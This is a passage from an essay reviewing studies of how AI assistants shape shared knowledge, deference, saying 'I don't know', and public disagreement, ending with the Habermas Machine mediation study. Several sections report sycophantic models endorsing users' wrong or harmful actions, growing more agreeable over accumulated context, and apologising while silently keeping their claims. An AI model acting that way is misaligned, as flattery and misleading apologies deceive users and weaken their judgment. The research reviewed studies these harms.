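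The key assumption is that AI makes common knowledge easier to get and leaves rare knowledge as hard to get as before. An assistant that translates an obscure treatise or finds a forgotten study makes rare knowledge easier to get too, which could weaken or even reverse the effect. Which description fits better depends partly on what people ask for. Peterson asked several models of the time what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Adding the word "diverse" to the question didn't make the answers more varied, but asking for lists from particular regions, such as China or the Islamic world, did. The newer models that wrote essays for Kim and colleagues varied their arguments when just told to.

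The harm also depends on other settings in the model. In the main version, AI leaves out everything more than three-quarters of a standard deviation from the centre, which is over two-fifths of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the harm was minimal. The narrowing built up over time only if each new generation took the existing public picture for the full range of what there was to know. Otherwise, the tails became thinner but the problem didn't keep getting worse. Peterson describes conditions under which knowledge would narrow, but we don't yet know whether they hold.

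### Better advice, less shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI's answers are narrow. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and people acquire the two together. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and a little about medicine in general, which her colleagues can use later. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to do that work. The patient does at least as well, but she and her colleagues miss what the diagnosis would have taught them about medicine.

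The stock of general knowledge then shrinks, which makes further effort less rewarding. In the basic version of the model, the stock eventually falls to zero if people cut back their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough. Welfare can therefore rise with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then fall. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare in the model.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the mechanism is credible but stress that much depends on how far people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has estimated. If professional standards or curiosity keep people working, there may be no collapse. The best evidence they cite comes from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's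 release. This fits the model, but the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, and programmers may have spent the time they saved on harder problems whose solutions they did share.

They also object that the model doesn't let AI produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of the model. A collapse is still possible there as long as AI's discoveries can't fully replace people's, but some general knowledge remains. AI already contributes to discoveries such as new proteins, so the outcome may depend as much on how far AI can replace human inquiry as on how much effort people give up.

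### How an accurate summary can hold back a new idea

A new idea usually starts with little evidence and few supporters, so an accurate summary of current opinion will give it little space. Readers then have good reason to work on something else. If they all do, nobody gathers the evidence that might have changed the summary, and later summaries will still be accurate and still discourage work on the idea. Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, raises this worry in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*. He argues that generative AI may stifle development even when it correctly reports what it learned in training, partly because orthodox views would face fewer challenges.

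The history of continental drift shows what a group could lose if its members' views were less varied. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents. An accurate assistant would have reported that most geologists rejected the theory, and why. As Kitcher recounts, a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway, and they were right that continents move.

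Copying can also make an established view look better supported than it is. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and uses the answer to write an article herself. An assistant that later searches the web may find her article and treat it as another source for the same list. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag it, because a person wrote every word. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause the same problem, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

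However, researchers have always read summaries of their field, often to find out what nobody has tried. An assistant that explained why geologists rejected continental drift would also have told an ambitious student that she needed to find a force that could move continents. Such a summary does harm if readers take "few experts believe this" to mean that the question is closed.

### When agreement is the point

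People inquire to reach well-supported conclusions, and once they reach them they should mostly agree. In the 1770s almost every European chemist believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had generally abandoned the theory, and chemistry had improved as a result. A community that kept its opinions varied whatever the evidence showed would not learn from that evidence.

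The models support this reply as much as they support the worry. In Condorcet's model, people help by being right more often than not and by making different mistakes. Someone who disagrees because she is usually misinformed adds variety but makes the majority less reliable. Under Kitcher's formula, too, everyone should work on the same method if the alternative is unpromising enough. For the 100 chemists above, this is the case when the better method is about 150 times as promising as the other.

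So the effect of losing variety depends on what people vary in and on the question. Varied wording doesn't make a group more accurate. On a factual question, such as whether San Francisco's landlords cut supply by 15 per cent, a city gains little from a range of opinions but a lot from a few people who check the original study instead of relying on the assistant's answer. Peterson similarly suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, somebody should read the book. When the question is what might work better than rent control, it helps if different cities try different policies, even if most experts would favour the same one.

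How much a city should protect sitting tenants when this harms newcomers is partly a question of values. Condorcet's theorem applies only where there is a correct answer, so it can't show whether agreement on this question makes a meeting wiser. But the people at the meeting still need to find out what the others want, and what they know that no assistant does. A tenant may have seen her landlord leave three flats empty since the spring, and nobody will hear about them if she reads out an assistant's summary instead.

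## Do people stop weighing reasons and stop saying "I don't know"?

A tenant who trusts an assistant over her own judgment may be reasoning well. If it is right more often than she is, following it makes her more likely to be right. But if everyone in a city does this, few people may eventually be able to tell when the assistant is wrong, and few may admit that they don't know something.

### Should an authority's answer replace your own reasons?

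The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on authority, argues that someone who recognises a reliable authority on a question should set aside her own reasons and believe what the authority says. Philosophers call this view preemption.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the tenant answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions about housing law correctly, and an assistant answers 90 per cent correctly. If she always follows the assistant, she will also be right 90 per cent of the time. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right only 80 per cent of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent.

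Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI systems, the view that users should replace their own reasons with the system's answer. An authority may have missed something the user knows. Users may also have learned to trust a bad authority, and without their own reasons they have little to judge it by. Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI, partly because people may assume that a system with a good record has already considered whatever they know. He defends a total evidence view, on which the assistant's answer is one reason among others, though often a strong one.

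In the housing-law example, both views give the tenant the same answers but different levels of confidence. The assistant is right about 95 per cent of the time when she agrees with it and about 79 per cent of the time when she disagrees. Under preemption she would be 90 per cent sure in either case. If she counts her own view as evidence, she still sides with the assistant when they disagree, but with more doubt, and she might say "I don't know" until she has looked further.

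Lange's rule is to defer to a proven system by default, with four exceptions. People should not defer if the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system's answer probably doesn't account for. A tenant who has seen three flats stand empty since the spring has a reason of this last kind.

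People need some knowledge of the subject to notice most of these exceptions. Lange argues that his rule would protect experts' skills because they would have to stay alert for problems. But a doctor can stay alert and still diagnose few patients herself, and she probably needs that practice to stay good at diagnosis.

### Why sensible people may stop checking

Checking a source also benefits people other than the person who does it. Suppose 1,000 residents rely on a figure from an assistant, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it is wrong. Checking takes an hour, and each resident would lose the equivalent of ten hours by relying on a wrong figure. On average, checking saves a resident only 12 minutes of her own time, so no one has a selfish reason to do it. But if one resident checked and told the rest, she would save the group 200 hours on average. A more accurate assistant makes checking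 even less worthwhile for each person. If the figure is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, which is the problem of correlated error.

People who don't check an assistant's answers may eventually lose the ability to check them. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this with accurate help in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Americans recruited online solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one. After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

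That experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could help weak participants meet that threshold. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on an initial test taken without AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the two groups' solving rates were 71 and 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

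Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The 61 per cent who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The two groups of users had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may have been keener to learn.

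These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just practised on the same kind of problem, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. Liu and colleagues cite two longer-term findings from education. Bastani and colleagues found that practising maths with GPT-4 made high-school students' later unaided work worse, although a version designed as a tutor partly avoided this. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. Evidence from workplaces is weaker. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies got worse at diagnosing without it, but Liu and colleagues class that research as correlational.

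### When there is always an answer to hand

People who can't check an answer can still say that they don't know, and this helps a group learn which of its questions are still open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, on whether an assistant makes people less willing to suspend judgment. In each experiment, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave an answer blank or say that they didn't know.

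When advice is good, people may stop saying "I don't know" because they have learned the answer. To rule this out, the researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 and 3 per cent. A later experiment with 843 people also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

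| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less, overrode it more and declined to answer a little more often. They still lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do in many search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent.

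The share of right answers fell from 28 to 11 per cent with the AI, so it also replaced answers that people would have got right by themselves. Such heavy reliance on advice is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

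Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose assistant usually gets facts right has good reason to expect a correct answer about the colour of a football kit, and the stronger models the researchers checked often did answer such questions correctly. The experiments show that people will give up "I don't know" for an answer whose quality they can't judge, but not that they were foolish to expect a good one.

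Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually correct. They probably would, since wrong answers were enough to produce the effect and few people seem to have spotted them. With an accurate assistant, though, most of the change would be an improvement, because a person who has just looked up the colour of the kit does know it. The harm would come from the assistant's occasional mistakes and from questions that nobody can answer yet, such as what rents in a city will be in ten years, though an honest assistant would say that nobody knows. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of research on how people check AI answers, reports that expressing uncertainty in an answer can change how much people rely on it.

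### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Shaw and Nave tested people by giving them advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the whole.

Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

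| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Advice followed, when people consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much people surrendered. The wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to think of first, so many who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Some may also have thought about the explanation and found it convincing without spotting the error. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, is better evidence of harm. It is an average over all the puzzles, including the roughly half on which people didn't consult the assistant.

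The same figures also support deferring. The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, more than people without it. If they had consulted and followed it as often regardless of its accuracy, they would have done better with any assistant that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time than with none. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would have solved about 69 per cent of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

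More worryingly, people had little sense of when to doubt the assistant. Access to it raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In a third experiment, some people earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent for people who got neither, and they also followed right advice slightly more often. So people can be more discerning, at least when they have money at stake and learn of their errors. Outside a laboratory, someone who repeats a wrong figure about rent control may never learn that it was wrong.

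### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Many assistants now display a "chain of thought", the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, or a summary of it. In principle, users could read the steps and catch mistakes. In November 2026, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argued in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the display may encourage deference instead. The steps make the system seem to think, and people who also believe that it knows more than they do may then accept its judgment in place of their own. The steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

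Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, did test the effect, with 752 people. Participants played hiring managers and predicted whether a company would hire each candidate, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the second half, they also saw a score for the candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. As in the example of the tenant and the empty flats, they had information the AI lacked, so under Lange's rule they should have relied on the AI less.

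People did rely on the AI less, though seeing its reasoning kept some of them from doing so. In the second half, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for those who saw a short version and 81.7 per cent for those who saw a long one. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points for those who saw the long version. Part of that difference may arise because the displayed reasoning had already slightly improved decisions in the first half, leaving less room for improvement. The effect is real but small, and all three groups made better decisions with the extra score.

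Other research suggests that people look at reasons but don't examine them closely. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed chains of reasoning, and their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that moral advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while bad reasons could make it less persuasive. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, links to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

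Expertise seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations made members of the public more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. If expertise does help, the reasoning an AI shows is most useful to people who could have done that reasoning themselves, and a community that wants to benefit from it still has to train such people.

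### Being right and being able to say why

Hila uses engineers and commuters to illustrate the difference between understanding the grounds for a belief, which he calls reflective knowledge, and merely having the belief from a reliable source. A commuter who drives over a bridge and the engineer who designed it may both correctly believe that it will hold, but only the engineer can explain why to someone who doubts it, or work out whether it could carry twice the traffic. The tenant who couldn't tell her neighbour how anyone knew that rent control caused the 15 per cent fall in supply is in the commuter's position.

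Hila accepts most of the objection that people have always depended on books, experts and search engines. He notes that students take most of their abstract knowledge on trust from textbooks and teachers, and that nobody has time to work through the reasons for everything they believe. But he requires that some people in each field understand the reasons, because they set the standards everyone else relies on and revise them when the evidence changes. A city can manage well if most residents can't defend the 15 per cent figure, as long as its housing researchers can.

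Assistants may make that condition harder to meet. Sourati and colleagues argue that assistants supply finished reasoning where textbooks supply only a method. If so, the engineer can now defer as the commuter does. Hila expects some self-correction, though. If people hand over so much reasoning that reliable knowledge stagnates, those who can still reason for themselves will become more valuable, and more people will want to learn how.

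Lack and colleagues suggest another difference: people learn how far to trust most machines by watching them fail. Anyone whose washing machine keeps finishing later than its display predicted will stop believing the display. But most people never find out whether an assistant's claim about history or law was correct. The same is true, however, of much that they read in an encyclopaedia or hear from a lawyer, so this doesn't set assistants apart from every older source.

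The contrast with search engines is even weaker. Marcoccia and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a search may turn up conflicting sources, which gives people a reason to pause, while an assistant gives one decisive answer. But they also cite 2015 research which found that searching the internet already led people to overrate how well they could explain things. In the British trial on political topics, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine.

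Assistants also have an advantage over books, because people can ask them to explain a claim. The tenant could have asked how the researchers reached their figure, and gone to the meeting able to explain it. But she had little reason to ask unless she expected someone to challenge her.

None of these experiments asked what people expect of each other. The participants answered in private, and a wrong answer cost them little or nothing. At a public meeting, someone who gives a confident answer and can't back it up risks looking foolish, and that risk may do more than 10 cents a question did to keep people saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether a threat to reputation would have a larger effect. Concern for reputation could also discourage people from admitting ignorance. If people come to hear "I don't know" as "I didn't bother to ask", saying it will look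 worse than repeating an answer one doesn't understand.

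## Do assistants weaken the practice of disagreeing?

At the rent control meeting, the tenant and the neighbour who questions her figure can each expect the other to hear them out, to answer objections or concede them, and to offer only reasons they are prepared to defend. Each can also expect the other not to leave just because the argument has become uncomfortable. These duties are tiring and sometimes embarrassing, so people keep to them partly because others would think less of them if they didn't.

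An assistant can make the duties easier to escape without stating anything false. If it takes the tenant's side, she may never hear a good case for the other side, or may feel no need to talk to her neighbour. If it gives her a good reason that she doesn't understand, she can repeat it but can't answer questions about it.

### Taking the user's side

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a mild case. Someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply on the discussion site Reddit explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. A fact-checker would find little to correct in GPT-4o's reply, but the reply doesn't mention the person who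 had to take the rubbish down.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that models endorse users 49 per cent more often than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is better read as a difference of 49 percentage points.

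For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model did one or the other for 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern held when they counted the other replies too.

They then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

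| Supportive reply compared with critical reply | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source of reply varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |

"Repair" meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. The supportive replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the results. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

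People rated the flattering, supportive replies as better, trusted their source 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Many also described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair, about as often as they did the critical one.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one live chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Criticism was fair in the imagined disputes, where most readers thought the person was at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. The critical chatbot therefore presumably pressed some participants to doubt themselves when they were in the right. The 10 per cent is the difference between the effects of flattery and condemnation, and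 the effect of a balanced reply could have been anywhere between the two. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

### Against a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot. It presented several perspectives, and a second model removed any praise or agreement from its replies. In one study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The study covered a single conversation and measured different outcomes than Cheng and colleagues did. Still, it suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

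The clearer effect was on whether people wanted to keep talking. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the expectation was about one confidant rather than a community. But they concern what people expect of each other, which few of the experiments on assistants have measured.

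A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from the people close to them. But they spent no less time with other people and were no less humble about their own opinions.

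Letting people choose an assistant's style might not help much. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### From quarrels to politics

These results concern quarrels between friends, which limits what they can show about public arguments. A person who supports rent control doesn't owe anyone an apology, and a speaker who holds firm against the majority may be helping the meeting. Public opponents also answer back, while a friend who is absent from the chat can't. Two of the findings could plausibly still apply: people became more certain after hearing only one side, and less interested in discussing the matter with anyone else.

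*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, provides direct evidence on certainty from three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots told to validate people made their political beliefs more extreme and more certain than those in the comparison groups. Disagreeable chatbots didn't make people less extreme, and people enjoyed them less and were less keen to use them again. An assistant that simply argues back is therefore a doubtful remedy.

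In the British trial, however, a GPT-4o told to be supportive changed beliefs no differently from the ordinary version. Ordinary GPT-4o may already have been so agreeable that the instruction added little, but the result is still a reason to doubt that flattery always hardens political opinion.

Assistants may also flatter people more in everyday use than a single session suggests. Researchers at Penn State had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, then tested five models with the accumulated conversations as context. Four of the five became more agreeable with that context, even where agreeing could make the answer less accurate. The study covered political explanations as well as personal advice, so the tendency auditors have found for assistants to lean towards a user's politics could grow with use.

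### When the user contradicts the assistant

People also disagree with assistants, which is a kind of practice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) classifies how models respond to objections. It draws on research into human conversation, which finds that people can object by disputing the claim itself, asking for evidence, questioning the speaker's competence or saying that the claim conflicts with established knowledge. If the speaker has given advice, they can also deny the speaker's right to give it or warn that it could do harm.

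Alnasser and colleagues wrote 210 questions on subjects from health to religion, put them to 14 models, and then had a simulated user object to the answers in each of these ways, mildly or strongly. They classified the 32,340 replies by what happened to the claim, whose authority the model appealed to, how it treated the user socially and what support it offered.

The models deferred to users far more in tone than in substance. They validated the user, with an apology, praise or agreement, in 85 per cent of replies and openly resisted in 2.3 per cent. They kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies and only softened it in another 18 per cent. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology. The models kept their claim in 59 per cent of those replies and in 68 per cent of the rest, so users could infer very little from an apology about whether the answer had changed.

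Assistants were usually right to keep their claims, since about 96 per cent of their first answers to the factual questions were correct and an objection such as "That's completely false" gives no reason to change one. Good debaters also stay polite while holding their position. The results count against the common view that assistants give way to anybody, though models varied widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent.

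An assistant that apologises for an answer and then repeats it can mislead users into thinking it has corrected itself, because between people "you're right, I'm sorry" normally means that the speaker withdraws the claim. People who get used to opponents who concede in tone and never take offence may also find human opponents harder to bear, but Alnasser and colleagues studied only the models' replies, not their effect on users. Their simulated users also objected only once, and they cite other research in which models became more sycophantic under sustained pressure.

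The replies gave reasons in 56 per cent of cases and named a source in 12 per cent. On health advice, 57 per cent of replies referred to an outside authority, often by telling the user to ask a doctor. On political advice, only 14 per cent did, probably because no profession is the accepted authority on politics. Someone who disputes an assistant's political advice is therefore mostly left arguing with the assistant.

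### Does it matter who chose the argument?

Listeners decide which arguments deserve an answer partly by looking at who is making them. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* describes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that authorship stops being a reliable guide when an AI system writes the text. On his account, when an expert takes the trouble to defend a view in her own words, that is "evidence about evidence", a sign that the argument is worth assessing before anyone has assessed it. An identical text from a language model would carry less of that evidence.

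Suppose a reader thinks that one in five unfamiliar views in her field deserves an hour of her time, and that experts are three times as likely to defend a deserving view as an undeserving one. Learning that an expert defends a view then raises its chance of deserving the hour from 20 to 43 per cent. If an assistant would defend any view equally fluently on request, learning that it has defended this one leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

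But someone usually asked for the text. A philosopher who picks a view and has an assistant write it up has still chosen that view, so part of the evidence survives. She puts in less effort, however, which matters because people seldom spend weeks defending something they haven't thought through. Schwitzgebel adds that approving a finished text is much more passive than writing one, and that an expert's choice of words reflects knowledge she may not know she has.

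Readers of Daily Nous raised two good objections. The first was that publication in a demanding journal already shows that a paper deserves attention, whoever wrote it. Another reader replied that published papers vary widely, and that the author has usually thought harder about the subject than any reviewer. The second objection was that nobody would refuse to read an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But mathematicians can check a proof step by step. Few political or philosophical arguments can be checked that way, so a reader depends more on signs of who vouches for them.

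In another comment, Patrick Lin pointed out that a person with an assistant can produce objections faster than anyone can answer them, so ignoring AI-written text may be a reasonable way to ration attention. That would protect listeners, but it would also excuse them from answering good objections. A second commenter, who had experimented with Claude, described losing the habit of reading charitably. They had always assumed that a difficult passage by a person made sense and was worth the effort to understand, but they didn't have that confidence in Claude's text. If people can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote what they're reading, they could start to doubt human opponents too.

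Schwitzgebel is writing about experts, and the tenant isn't one. Her decision to speak is weak evidence of whether rent control works, but it shows people at the meeting that the issue affects her enough to give up an evening. An assistant weakens that signal by letting people write a polished letter to the council in two minutes.

### Reasons that nobody answers for

*Unowned Reasons*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, argues that the main danger of generative AI to democracy is a loss of answerability. It holds that when an institution makes a binding decision, an identifiable person should have a duty to defend, revise or withdraw each reason behind it. If an agency adopts an AI-written justification that nobody there can defend, the thesis considers the decision democratically deficient even when every word of the justification is accurate. Signatures may make this worse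 by suggesting that an official can answer for the reasons when nobody can, which the thesis calls "answerability theater".

Ministers have always signed documents they didn't write. This is an obvious objection to the thesis, but the thesis is about whether someone can defend a reason, not who wrote it. A person makes a borrowed reason her own by being able to say why it holds and what would change her mind. A minister can get there by questioning the civil servant who drafted the paper and learning the case well enough to defend it in Parliament, and she could do the same with an assistant's draft.

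A harder objection is that answerability can conflict with accuracy. Suppose an assistant finds a sound reason to reject a housing scheme, but no official fully understands the reason. The thesis recommends excluding a reason that nobody can answer for, which may lead to a worse decision. But the rule has a practical justification as well as a democratic one. If researchers later retract a study that the reason relies on, somebody has to notice and reopen the decision, and an official who never understood the reason is unlikely to.

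The thesis limits its claim to binding institutional decisions. A resident at a public meeting has a weaker duty because she decides nothing by speaking, and a rule that people may cite only what they fully understand would silence most of them. It seems enough for the tenant to say where the 15 per cent figure comes from and admit that she can't explain it, but the council that votes on rent control should be able to explain it.

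### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence that AI can help people handle disagreement comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the study, mostly in groups of five, considering questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

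Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and kept the winner. It repeated this process to produce several candidates, which the members themselves ranked. The members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

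In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement, earning a bonus if the others preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

Opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among other participants who only read and rated each other's opinions. However, the gain may come more from mediation than from AI, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

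The statements preserved minority views. The researchers placed each opinion and each statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, and calculated how much weight the statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. But when people in divided groups changed their opinions, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 per cent. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the majority may often have had the better case.

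These are averages, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a minority needs a guarantee in every case. The machine's voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. In the paper's example, the system drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult.

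They propose giving groups a veto in proportion to their size. A coalition with a share *s* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the possible alternatives. A united 30 per cent could block anything that they all rank below more than 70 per cent of the alternatives, which would easily rule out the insult. In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, the machine's voting rule sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement usually did well if the researchers had matched them to the population.

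Tessler and colleagues repeated their main results with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. But this was the same team using the same system, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested such tools. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg have questioned why people liked the machine's statements. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, MINT Research's summary of their letter, participants may have trusted the system because they thought it objective and misunderstood the choices behind its design, a mistake similar to the one people made about the flattering chatbots.

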